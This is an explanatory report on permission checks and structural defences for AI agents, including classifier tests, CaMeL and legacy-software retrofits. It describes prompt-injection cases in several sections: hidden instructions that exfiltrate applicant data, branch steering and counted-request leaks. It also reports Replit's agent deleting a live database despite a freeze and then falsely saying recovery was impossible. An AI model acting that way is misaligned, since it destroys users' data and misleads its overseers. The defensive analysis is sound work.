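Anthropic is evaluating its own product. It reports no false-alarm rate for the classifier that caught 89% in the August test, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% figure comes from an earlier version and different data, so the two figures don't describe the same version.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and users may choose different modes for different work.

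In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's post of the same name, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant clicking. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asks for more independent confirmation. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that can cause harm.

An independent test in November was much less favourable. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 actions outside the permitted scope and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones. When the researchers submitted the same 24 actions twice more, the classifier approved 10 and then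 16.

The benchmark deliberately leaves the scope of each task unclear. In one task, a user asks for the deletion of old experiment files without saying whose. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files, and the checker approves. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating what the agent could change, and had the checkers judge the same actions again:

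| Checker | Wrongly approved, before and after | Wrongly blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, 8% | 42%, 2% |
| Codex | 92%, 20–26% | 10%, 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, 20% | 29%, 2% |

When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, none of the 384 runs included an out-of-scope action. Replacing the checkers with stronger models brought no such improvement. The added sentences were complete because they came from the benchmark's answer key, but a company's own rules may have gaps. Even so, the result is good evidence for writing down permissions before an agent starts, whether a program or a model will apply them.

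A written limit still has to be binding. In one run with the added sentences, Codex rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, but approved 16 of them. Yang and colleagues found that Codex, in giving its reasons, usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible.

### Refusal, classifier or person

A fixed refusal suits an action that nobody should need to perform and that a program can recognise from reliable data. The retailer's examples are refunds larger than the payment and refunds to a new card. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro ban commands that delete a folder and everything in it. Such bans belong in the organisation's managed deny rules. The classifier also has a block list, written in prose, but Anthropic warns that a developer's personal exception can override some of the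 organisation's entries in it.

Human approval is worth requiring when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo, few actions need review, and the reviewer can find out something the program can't. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks each tool call by hand when working on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, has stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people.

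A classifier suits actions that are too frequent for a person to review and too varied for a rule to cover, provided the company can tolerate some misses. Most shell commands and the retailer's replies to customers fit this description. Refunds don't, because rules can determine most of the decision.

Choosing "ask" when managers can't agree on a rule may mostly postpone the decision. Yan let another 35 participants set their own rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the prompts for actions beyond the task. This group blocked 40% of such actions, compared with 60% for participants who reviewed every action individually. Yan recruited some of the group later than the others, so the gap may not be exact. But participants had explicitly approved 90% of the unwanted actions that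 went ahead.

### An approval threshold for 200 refunds a day

As an illustration, suppose the retailer's agent handles 200 refunds a day. Of these, 180 are for $100 or less and average $30, and the other 20 average $200. In each group, 2% are bad claims that pass every rule. A careful check by staff takes three minutes and catches 80% of the bad claims. A hurried check takes eight seconds, as in Yan's study, and catches 14%, as in Anthropic's study. Staff cost $25 an hour.

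| Arrangement | Staff time per day | Staff cost | Bad refunds prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried check of all 200 | 27 minutes | $11 | $26 |
| Careful check of all 200 | 10 hours | $250 | $150 |
| Careful check of the 20 above $100 | 1 hour | $25 | $64 |

Carefully checking every refund costs more than it saves. Checking only the large ones prevents more than twice as much loss as hurriedly checking them all.

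The same assumptions give a break-even point. A careful check costs $1.25 and prevents, on average, a loss of 2% × 80% = 1.6% of the refund. It pays for itself when:

amount × 0.016 > $1.25, or amount > $78

The managers' $100 threshold is therefore reasonable. If bad claims doubled to 4%, the break-even point would fall to $39. The calculation leaves out the annoyance to honest customers who have to wait, and including it would justify a higher threshold.

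The 80% figure is the weakest assumption, and the retailer can test it. As in Anthropic's study, the retailer could occasionally put a fake claim in the queue, with payment disabled, and see whether staff refuse it. The approval screen should show the photo, the order and the customer's earlier refunds, because a prompt like "Approve $120?" gives staff nothing to check.

A high approval rate alone isn't enough reason for managers to raise the approval threshold. Interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approvals can reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

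### Who may change the rules

The retailer's managers should own the figures, and its developers should own the code that applies them. Staff who approve refunds should be able to decide individual cases but not edit rules, and the agent should have no write access to the figures or the code. Every change needs a named requester, a reason and a second person to review it, and version control can record all three.

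Claude Code applies a similar principle to its files. Its classifier ignores exceptions in a project's settings, because otherwise anyone who can change the repository could grant themselves permission. A company can also have Claude Code run a script that logs each settings file change it detects.

A solver can show whether an edit widens access, but an edit that narrows access can also cause problems. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that surrounds an agent's model, describes a change that hid files containing passwords and passed a security review. A later test on ordinary work showed that the change also stopped agents in some folders from reading settings their projects needed. The paper recommends running a fixed set of ordinary tasks after every security change and comparing the verdicts before and after. The retailer can reuse its replay of past refunds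 for this comparison.

### Exceptions, old permissions and new tools

Suppose the manufacturer recalls the coffee grinder and agrees to fund refunds on older orders until the end of January 2027. The retailer can add an exception to its Cedar rule against refunds on orders more than 90 days old:

```
unless {
  resource.recalled &&
  context.now < datetime("2027-02-01")
}
```

The ban applies to recalled products again on 1 February, even if everyone has forgotten the exception. Without an end date, the exception would stay in force until someone remembered to remove it.

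Permissions also accumulate as developers answer approval prompts. When a developer answers a prompt for a shell command with "don't ask again", Claude Code can save a permission that applies to every later session in that repository, whereas an approval to edit files ends with the session. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own permission for shell commands, and Anthropic found that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Auto mode now suspends the broadest of these permissions while it is on.

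Standing approvals may not reflect a considered decision. In a small survey in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. The paper's system limits each standing approval to a specific boundary, so one click no longer approves every use of a tool.

New tools cause the opposite problem, because no rule mentions them yet. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) lists the main threats to such systems, including plugins and tool servers that give an agent more abilities than its user expected. Default deny blocks new tools, but it doesn't help when developers rename a banned tool if a permission covers the new name and the ban still refers to the old name. Claude Code warns at startup about most bans that match no known tool, and the retailer's tests could include the same check.

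Most of these problems leave traces if each log entry records the rule that applied, the version of the policy, the time taken and the name of any approver:

| Problem | Signal |
|---|---|
| Staff approve without looking | Approvals take a few seconds, or refusals become rarer towards the end of a shift |
| The threshold no longer fits | Refunds cluster just below $100, or staff refuse far more than the 2% the managers assumed |
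| Someone changed a rule without review | Log entries show a policy version with no matching approval |
| A rule is too strict | It blocks many refunds that staff later pay by hand |
| An exception has outlived its purpose | It hasn't applied for months, or someone keeps extending its end date |
| Permissions have accumulated | The agent holds permissions that no call has used for 90 days |
| A new tool has no rule | Every call to it fails, and Cedar names no policy as the reason |
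| A ban refers to a renamed tool | Its matches drop to zero after a software update |

The log needs separate entries for actions the policy refuses and actions blocked because the policy check failed. When Claude Code's classifier fails to return a verdict, Claude Code blocks the action but doesn't add it to the list of recent denials. If the retailer's log worked the same way, a crashed policy engine could stop every refund without any denials appearing in the log.

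## Adding controls to an agent already in use

Suppose the retailer had launched its agent without writing any rules. To save time, its developers gave the agent a single tool that can send any web request to any address, along with the administrator's key to the shop system. The key lets the agent look up orders, issue refunds and send email, but also pay new recipients, change prices and create more keys. Six months later the agent handles 200 refunds a day, and the managers want to restrict what it can do without switching it off.

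A sensible order is to list the agent's tools and credentials, route its calls through one point, and log those calls before blocking any. The next steps are to replace broad tools with narrow ones and cut back the agent's credentials. Restructuring the agent comes last, and only if it still poses too much risk. The early steps take little work, are easy to undo, and show what the later ones would break.

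### Retrofitting the retailer's agent

The list has to cover what the agent can do as well as what it does. The key's settings show its permissions, and the shop system's access log shows which of them the agent has used. The log also shows who else uses the key, which here turns out to include the warehouse software and a script that the accountants run at the end of each month. An illustrative month of the agent's requests might look like this:

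| Request | Times in the month | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read an order | 21,000 | Build an order lookup tool |
| Send an email | 6,400 | Build an email tool |
| Issue a refund | 6,000 | Build a refund tool |
| Change a delivery address | 310 | Leave to staff for now |
| Pay a new recipient | 2 | Block today, and find out who got the money |

A team designing the agent on paper might never have thought of address changes, so the log is an advantage of starting late. But the log can't show requests that haven't come up yet, such as refunds for a product recall, or what an attacker could make the agent do with permissions it has never used.

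Next, the developers send the agent's requests through a proxy, a program that receives each request and passes it on. This takes new network settings but no new agent code. The proxy has to read encrypted requests, so the agent's machine must trust the proxy's certificate. A firewall rule also has to block all other outbound connections, except those to the model provider, so that the agent can't bypass the proxy.

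At first the proxy runs most of its rules in log-only mode. It can block payments to new recipients and the creation of keys from the first day, because no customer's request needs them. Refunds are harder, since in log-only mode the agent can still pay the wrong person while the managers study the log. In the meantime, the proxy could block refunds above $100 and staff could handle them by hand.

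The developers then build the three narrow tools, put the refund rules inside the refund tool and rewrite the prompt to match. Hong and colleagues found that typed tools reduced violations even before they added checks. They suggest that a company can drop rules that code already enforces from the prompt. This would save tokens and might help the model follow the remaining instructions, but they didn't test it. The retailer can try the new tools on a tenth of its chats before it moves the rest. It must then remove the web-request tool, because the agent could otherwise keep using it to bypass the refund tool and issue refunds.

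The retailer can now safely withdraw the administrator's key. It gives each tool, the warehouse software and the accountants' script a separate key with the permissions each needs. It disables the old key but waits until after the end of the month to delete it, in case another forgotten program depends on it. Revoking the key on the first day would have stopped the warehouse. But if the shop system can remove single permissions from a key, the retailer should immediately remove the old key's right to pay new recipients, unless the accountants use that right to pay suppliers.

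After these steps, text hidden in a delivery note can still influence which permitted calls the agent makes. Removing that influence would require rebuilding the agent, which is probably not worth the effort when the tools are this strict.

### What a wrapper cannot supply

Much of this work requires no changes to the agent's code. A proxy or gateway can limit addresses, amounts and the number of requests, and a sandbox can limit access to files and network connections. FORGE and Progent also work with existing agents by intercepting their tool calls.

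However, a wrapper can check only the information it receives. When the old agent requests a refund with the administrator's key, nothing in the request identifies the customer in the chat. Developers therefore have to change the application's code so that it passes along the customer's login token.

When Hong and colleagues added checks to existing benchmark tools, 6 of the 16 airline tools and 6 of the 8 medical tools needed new arguments, while the voice assistant for cars needed none. A new argument also changes the tool description the model reads, which could change how the agent behaves, so a company should test its agent again afterward.

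Adding an argument doesn't recover every missing fact. For example, if an application pastes delivery notes and staff instructions into one block of text, a later check can't reliably identify who wrote each sentence.

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes controls that should need no new architecture, no retraining and no extra waiting time. One is a certificate listing the tools and files an agent may use, which ordinary code checks and can use to refuse a call. The paper also proposes tags around untrusted text, defensive instructions and written policies. These are easy to add to a live agent because they go into the model's prompt, but the model may not follow them.

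### CaMeL's separation of planning and reading

CaMeL replaces the loop in which an agent reads one result and then chooses its next call, so it can't be added as a wrapper around an existing agent. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2025 as a defence against prompt injection. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to separate the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text.

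Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the parts work together. The planning model sees the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. Before any tool runs, it writes the whole task as a program in a restricted form of Python. For the broken coffee grinder, a simplified program might be:

```
order  = look_up_order("A1001")
damage = read_untrusted("What is broken?", order.delivery_notes)
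issue_refund("A1001", order.paid)
send_email("A1001", "We have refunded your order. Damage: " + damage)
```

An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and stores their results in variables whose values the planning model never receives. The function `read_untrusted` passes the delivery notes to a second model, which has no tools and can only return an answer. If the notes contain an instruction to refund every order on the account, the second model may try to follow it, but it can only put unexpected text into `damage`.

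Strange text can still do harm here because it ends up in an email to the customer. The interpreter therefore tags each value with its sources and who may read it, and anything computed from that value keeps the tags. Before each tool call, a policy written in Python checks the arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call. The retailer's policy could refuse any email that includes text from delivery notes.

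The guarantee follows from what each part can read:

plan = planner(request, tool descriptions)

tool calls = plan(tool results)

An attacker who writes a delivery note controls part of the tool results but can't change the plan, so the agent can't make a call that the plan doesn't contain. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity. The attacker may still influence which branch of the plan runs. If the plan is to refund damaged items and ask for a photo of the others, a note that falsely reports damage could trigger a refund.

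The attacker may also influence the values in a planned call. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models CaMeL mathematically and proves a guarantee of this type, gives the example of an agent that takes a recipient's address from an untrusted email. Text injected into that email can change the address, but not the subject or body of the agent's message. The address keeps its untrusted label, so a policy can block its use.

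Like Conseca, Progent and Trident, CaMeL assumes that the user is honest, so the retailer would still need its refund rules. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes another gap. If a program makes one web request for each unit of a secret number, anyone who can count the requests learns the number.

The retailer could keep its narrow tools if it adopted CaMeL, but it would need a new loop, new prompts and a policy for each tool. It would also have to document the exact format of each tool's results, because the planning model writes code to process those results without seeing them. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to both benchmarks they used, and they consider it a modest, one-time job.

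The old agent with its single web-request tool would be a poor starting point, because a policy could not easily distinguish requests by what they do. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about agents that operate a computer through its screen, where a click might log in or delete data depending on where it lands.

### What CaMeL costs, and where it has been tried

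An agent that plans without seeing any results completes fewer tasks. Tallam and Miller cite an early completion rate of 67% on AgentDojo and attribute many of the failures to treating all untrusted data as equally risky. This can't be the only cause, because Peters-Gill and colleagues still saw large losses with all the policies switched off. On 112 professional tasks shared among several agents, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models probably write better programs, so the loss may keep shrinking as models improve.

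The measured benefit is also smaller for stronger models. Without CaMeL, attacks on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded in 36.1% of runs with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. But the benchmark's attacks were written in advance, so it doesn't measure CaMeL's benefit against attackers who adapt, where its guarantee is most valuable. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that such attackers have succeeded against every frontier model in a large test.

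*ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also significantly slower than lightweight defences such as filters. CaMeL may have to rewrite its program after an error, and it needs extra model calls to read untrusted text.

Giving each agent its own CaMeL doesn't secure a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues had three such agents, all using GPT-5.2, send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address as well. The coordinating agent pasted the summary into its instructions to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planner treated everything it received as the user's request, so it added the email to its plan.

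The researchers fixed this by passing data separately from instructions and having the interpreter reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across the five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with the fix. The fix lowered the task completion rate on the professional benchmark by another 3.2 points. A company could therefore retrofit every agent individually and still have this gap.

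Planning everything in advance is much harder for an agent that operates a computer, because the planner can't see the screen. Foerster and colleagues had the planner prepare for many possible screens, which took an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches per program, compared with about five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. Their agent kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. They report that reaching this level took about as much engineering as earlier frameworks for such agents. Reports of engineering effort are rare, and this one doesn't measure it in hours or money.

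A plan with so many branches also gives an attacker more options. In one attack, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice, and the agent clicks on it because the plan includes a step for closing cookie notices. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) counters this by assigning permitted destinations and tools to each branch before the agent starts, so developers have more to specify in advance.

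Because the plan is a program, software can also check it before any tool runs. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, searches each plan for a path that breaks a rule, such as disconnecting a computer from the network without approval. If it finds one, the planning model receives that path and writes a new plan. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

*CapLite* (2026) uses a similar separation for small models, which completed only 25.6% of ordinary tasks. Removing the component that checks calls raised the completion rate by 5.6 percentage points but let 106 of 7,432 attacks succeed. For an agent that reads suppliers' emails and pays their invoices, the lost utility may be acceptable. A team that hasn't written its agent loop yet also has less code to discard.

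### Replit's shared database

The coding service Replit added a structural control after the lack of it had caused visible damage. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, which SaaStr says held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

Lemkin had told the agent to freeze changes, with eleven warnings in capital letters, but nothing outside the model enforced the freeze. The agent then wrongly claimed that recovery was impossible. SaaStr recovered the data, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that covered databases.

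The app used the same database for development and live data, which SaaStr says it had never expected. This made the problem hard to solve with a wrapper. A proxy could have blocked every command that deletes a table, but an agent building an app has good reasons to delete test tables. With two databases and separate credentials, the agent could have deleted test tables without being able to delete live ones.

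It is less clear why the agent ran the command. SaaStr repeats the agent's own explanation, that it "panicked" when its queries returned nothing, but a model's explanation of its own actions is weak evidence. Lemkin didn't publish the full sequence of prompts. The Stack doubts that a quickly built test project should be called production. NDTV reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem.

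Masad announced within days that Replit had begun separating development databases from live ones, starting with new apps, with other users to follow. Replit had already mentioned this separation in an announcement apparently from May 2025, so the incident may have hastened a planned change. Replit also promised a mode for planning without changing code, and gave the agent access to its documentation so it could describe recovery correctly. SaaStr welcomed the changes but said they still didn't enforce a true freeze.

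According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database and reads it only through a copy. Changes to the structure of the development database reach the live one when the user publishes the app and approves them. This separation covers the databases that Replit manages, so a user who has connected the app to an outside database has to keep its live data separate.

Separating the databases also creates more work. Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that changes were simple with a shared database, but separate ones required a system for carrying changes across. Users must confirm any column rename when publishing, or they lose the column's data. They also pay for the live database's storage and computing time, and publishing may briefly take their app offline. In the forum thread *Support for moving and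 updating databases between dev and production*, a user who had 84 tables in development and deliberately kept only 71 live worried that publishing would alter the live database.

The oldest shared connections took the longest to remove. When a user copied an app under Replit's earlier system, the copy kept the original's database address, so two published apps could write to the same data. Replit shut these shared databases down on 8 June 2026, nearly eleven months after the deletion, and gives instructions for apps that stopped working as a result. It was also moving databases to its own infrastructure, so the disruption wasn't entirely due to the deletion. Replit doesn't report the engineering hours in its accounts of the change.

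### What each route costs

| Cost | Specifying before launch | Adding controls later |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Developers build narrow tools and write rules, including some for requests that nobody makes | Developers build the same tools and rules, plus a proxy, and move other programs off shared keys and databases |
| Lost utility | Rules may block requests that nobody foresaw. CaMeL cost 13 to 22 points of completed tasks on one benchmark | Logging costs almost nothing, but new tools and refusals can disrupt an agent that worked well with the old ones |
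| Delay | The launch waits for the rules | The agent keeps its broad permissions during the work, or staff take over part of its job |
| Gaps in coverage | The rules depend on what people managed to imagine | The log shows only what has already happened, and copied keys or unrecorded facts may escape the new checks |

Much of the work is the same whenever the retailer starts, because it needs the same three tools and refund rules. Starting late takes more work where other people and programs have come to depend on the old arrangement, as the warehouse did on the administrator's key. A retrofit two weeks after launch might therefore take hardly more work than a careful design, and the managers could use the log to avoid writing rules they don't need.

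None of the studies described so far has measured this difference on the same agent. The medical experiment by Hong and colleagues comes closest, but it compared finished sets of tools and didn't count the hours each took to build. Its results would be the same if developers had built the typed tools before launch or a year later. To measure the effect of waiting, researchers could give two teams the same agent, have one team write its controls before launch and the other write them three months after launch, and compare their working hours, wrongly refused requests and bad refunds.

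## What late security has cost in other software

Nobody has yet compared early and late controls on agents, so the claim that late controls cost more rests mainly on evidence from older software. Programmers have argued for decades about how much delay adds to the cost of fixing a mistake. Some have also added access controls to large programs not designed for them.

### Boehm's curve

Slashdot's *Software Defects* repeats a common version of the claim, in which a mistake that costs $1 to fix in the requirements costs $10 in design, $100 during coding and $1,000 in testing. The reasoning is plausible, because changing one sentence in the requirements can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, along with the tests and manuals that depend on them.

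The claim that software mistakes cost more to fix the later they are found goes back to Barry Boehm, who reported it in 1976 and popularised it in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. His curve combined figures on large systems from IBM, Bell Labs, the telephone company GTE and the defence contractor TRW. On the larger projects, the cost of fixing a mistake rose about a hundredfold before the software reached its users. The cost rose less steeply on small projects.

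*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every later citation back to this book or Boehm's related papers. The four companies' studies did not publish their individual data points, and two leave unclear whether "cost" means hours of work or money.

Much of the later support is weaker than it looks. A 2004 report on NASA projects lists nine sets of figures from earlier sources. Menzies and colleagues found that only Boehm's set came from real project data, while four were invented examples and one was a pen-and-paper exercise. The report's own figures, from five NASA projects, fit Boehm's curve closely, but the underlying data is no longer available. Another popular set of ratios is attributed to the IBM Systems Sciences Institute. According to *Rubric*, an online note on their origin, the institute was a corporate training programme, and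 any data behind the ratios dates from 1981 or earlier.

Some of the old evidence also shows a smaller gap between early and late fixes. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain non-critical mistakes took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it. Slashdot reports that by 2001 Boehm himself put the ratio of late to early repair costs for small, non-critical systems closer to 5 to 1 than 100 to 1.

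### 171 newer projects

Menzies and colleagues looked for the effect in 171 projects run by 45 organisations between 2006 and 2014, including banking systems, web applications and medical devices. Most were small, with a median team size of six and a median duration of 61 days. All of them used the Team Software Process, in which developers record how long their work takes and when each mistake was introduced and removed, and a trained coach checks the records.

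The researchers took the time spent on a review or a round of testing and divided it by the number of mistakes removed. The result covers finding a mistake, repairing it and checking the repair. The median times, in minutes, were:

| When the mistake arose | First review or inspection | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 | 12 | 15 | 11 |
| Planning | 8 | 24 | – | – |
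| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Coding | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

A widely copied version of Boehm's chart shows a fortyfold increase between requirements and acceptance testing, which would turn a 13-minute fix into one of almost nine hours. No increase here was close to that large. Only planning mistakes that lasted until unit testing took reliably longer to fix, by a factor of three. The method of dividing up the time can overstate how long fixes took during long tests, so it probably didn't hide a large increase.

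A small increase is harder to rule out. The slowest tenth of requirements mistakes took at least 42 minutes each to fix when found in the first review and at least 126 when found in system testing. Fix times varied so much that the researchers couldn't tell this difference from chance. ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* fitted a curve to 7,000 mistakes from another project. On that curve, fix time rises with the square root of the number of stages between making a mistake and finding it, so a mistake found four stages later takes twice as long to fix as one found after a single stage.

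The study stops before delivery, so it doesn't measure the cost of repairing software that people already use. Its teams also followed a disciplined process with frequent reviews, and removed 44% of mistakes before coding began. Because of these limits, Menzies and colleagues conclude only that the effect isn't a general law. In a review also titled *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Wilson (2021) accepts the result after teaching Boehm's curve for more than twenty years.

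For an agent, the result suggests that many rules can wait. If the retailer changes its refund limit from $500 to $100, a developer edits one line, however long the agent has been running. Menzies and colleagues accept that early decisions about a system's basic structure may still be very expensive to reverse. Their example is an aircraft carrier, whose overall design has to come first, while the software for its lifts and radar displays can change later. The retailer's shared administrator key is more like the ship's overall design, because the warehouse software had come to depend on it.

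A security mistake can also do damage before it is fixed, even if the fix is quick. Adding a check that an order belongs to the customer might take 15 minutes, whether before or after deployment. But at 200 refunds a day, an agent that ran for six months without the check would have issued about 36,000 unchecked refunds.

### Adding access checks to Linux

The kernel is the core of Linux and controls files, memory and devices. In 2001, it relied mainly on permissions set by each file's owner, so an attacker who took over a program could usually do anything that program's user could do. At that year's Linux Kernel Summit, the US National Security Agency (NSA) presented SELinux, which can confine each program to what its job requires. According to *Linux Security Module Framework*, Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, accepted the need for better access control but wanted a general framework that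 competing security projects could plug into.

*Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002) describes a framework that added hooks throughout the Linux kernel. Just before the kernel uses a file, process or network connection, a hook calls a separate policy module, which can refuse the operation.

Checking system calls, the fixed set of requests that programs make to the kernel, would have been easier because it required no changes to the kernel's code. But a program could get approval to open a harmless file, then make the same file name point to a secret file before the kernel opened it. A check on system calls may also lack information that is determined only later in the kernel.

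Even inside the kernel, a hook in the obvious place could lack information it needed. The kernel already had a function that checked file permissions, but when a program created a directory, that function didn't receive the directory's name. Wright and colleagues therefore put a separate hook in the code that creates directories.

The work was much simpler where privilege checks already went through a single function. More than 500 places in the kernel called a function named `capable` to check whether a program had special privileges, and changing that one function covered them all. Elsewhere, access decisions were mixed with error handling. The developers expected untangling them to introduce new security bugs, so they left the old checks in place. Most hooks can therefore block actions the kernel would have allowed, but can't override its refusals.

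In *Retrofitting Legacy Code for Authorization Policy Enforcement*, the slides for a PhD defence, Ganapathy estimates that the project took about two years. The developers placed the hooks by hand and missed some places. Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002) explain in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* that hooks inside the kernel are more secure and faster than checks on system calls, but it is harder to verify that they cover everything.

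In *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, the same three researchers (Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger, 2002) searched for gaps with a tool that analyses source code. They labelled each file or other protected object "unchecked" when a function first obtained it and "checked" once a hook had approved it. The tool then reported any route by which an unchecked object could reach code that required a checked one. They found several potential vulnerabilities and showed that an attacker could exploit one of them. They published a fix, which later versions of the kernel included.

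### Two years on the X server

The X server displays the windows of other programs on Linux and similar systems. Its designers wanted those programs to cooperate, so they did little to keep them apart, and one program could change the contents of another's window. In early 2003, the NSA began adding access checks to the server by hand, which took about two years.

SELinux alone couldn't solve the problem. When a user copies text from a top-secret window into an unclassified one, the text passes through the X server, where the kernel can't easily tell what is happening. So the check has to be inside the server.

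Ganapathy, Jaeger and Jha (2006), whose paper has the same title as the slides, say the main challenge is finding the right places in the code. Earlier researchers had listed 59 operations that needed protection, 22 of them on windows, but had described them only informally. A programmer can't tell from a description such as "make a window visible" which lines of code do it, and several functions may do it in different ways.

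The first tool records what the server does while someone performs a visible action, such as opening a window. It then removes the steps that also occur during other actions, such as closing the window. The recordings averaged about 54,000 steps, but the comparison left about 15 functions for a person to examine. The tool then searches the rest of the code for the same pattern, and a second tool inserts a check wherever it appears.

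This took only a few hours of manual work, but the task was smaller than the two-year job because the researchers started with a finished list of operations and protected only those on windows. The tools can miss a way of performing an operation if it never occurs in a recording. They also sometimes flag too much. Of 20 functions flagged for one operation, only 10 performed it. The added checks slowed the server by an average of 2%.

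### Where agents differ from old programs

The retailer's developers can skip most of this search because their agent has three named tools and every call to them passes through the same loop. Similarly, 500 parts of the Linux kernel called `capable`. The developers still have to watch for changes between a check and the action it approves, so the refund tool compares the amount and records the refund in one transaction.

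A Linux security module may start after programs have opened files, and those files have no security label. The module can ignore them, label them all at once or label each one when a program next uses it. The retailer would have a similar problem if it began recording who wrote each delivery note. Its existing notes would have no recorded author, so a cautious rule would treat them as untrusted.

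Agents lose much of their advantage when their tools are very general. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) warn that checking only the final tool calls can leave gaps. For agents that control a browser, they describe ceLLMate, which checks the resulting web requests rather than the clicks and keystrokes, with help from the website's developers. As with the X server, someone has to work out which low-level steps perform the action that matters.

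Agents also mix data with instructions, which makes a call harder to judge even when the check is in the right place. A Linux hook can rely on a program's security label because an ordinary program's purpose is fairly stable, but an agent's purpose can change when it reads instructions in a delivery note.

Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents that encounter instructions in data to web pages that load code from other sites. A browser usually knows which address a script came from and can limit what it may do. An agent often has no reliable record of where an instruction came from, and it can't ignore all instructions in data, because some of them, such as a tool's documentation, are useful. Finding where an agent needs checks probably takes less work than the two-year Linux projects suggest, but those projects offer little guidance on whether an agent should trust what it has read.

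### Android's new code

Google took another approach to old security problems in Android, its operating system for phones. Programs written in C and C++ can have memory-safety bugs, such as writing past the end of the space reserved for some data. Attackers can use these bugs to take control of a device. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of them. Google began using Rust for new code rather than rewriting all of Android.

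According to Google (2024), memory-safety bugs made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not shrink only because other kinds of bugs became more common.

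The change in language probably explains much of this, because the share has closely followed the languages developers use for new code. However, Google acknowledges that it was also making its older code safer at the same time.

Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 in its C and C++ code. The Rust figure is very uncertain because it comes from a single bug in about five million lines. But even if the code had four more undiscovered bugs, the rate would be only one per million lines, a thousandth of the rate for C and C++.

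Google found that bug, in a program that reads image files, before any public release. It was in the roughly 4% of the Rust code where developers can bypass some of Rust's protections. Android's memory allocator, which protects both old and new code, would have stopped an attacker from exploiting it.

Rust, the safer language, doesn't seem to have slowed developers down. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and Google had to undo medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Many developers worked in both languages, which makes the comparison fairer. But Google didn't assign tasks to languages at random, so some of the difference may be because the Rust tasks were easier.

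The retailer could similarly give its agent narrow tools for each new job while it gradually replaces the old ones. This would help less than it did at Google as long as the agent kept its general web-request tool. An attacker has to find a bug in old C++ code before exploiting it, but the agent's tool list already describes what the web-request tool can do. Rust's rule against writing outside a program's own memory also suits almost every program, whereas no programming language can supply the right refund limit.

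### When rules come too early

The X server's access-control extension, which predates the NSA's project, shows that an early rule can be wrong. It divided programs into two fixed groups, trusted and untrusted, and controlled only what passed between the groups. If three programs handled top-secret, confidential and unclassified material, two of them had to share a group, and the extension did not keep those two apart. Ganapathy and colleagues needed finer checks to stop someone from pasting text from a confidential window into an unclassified one.

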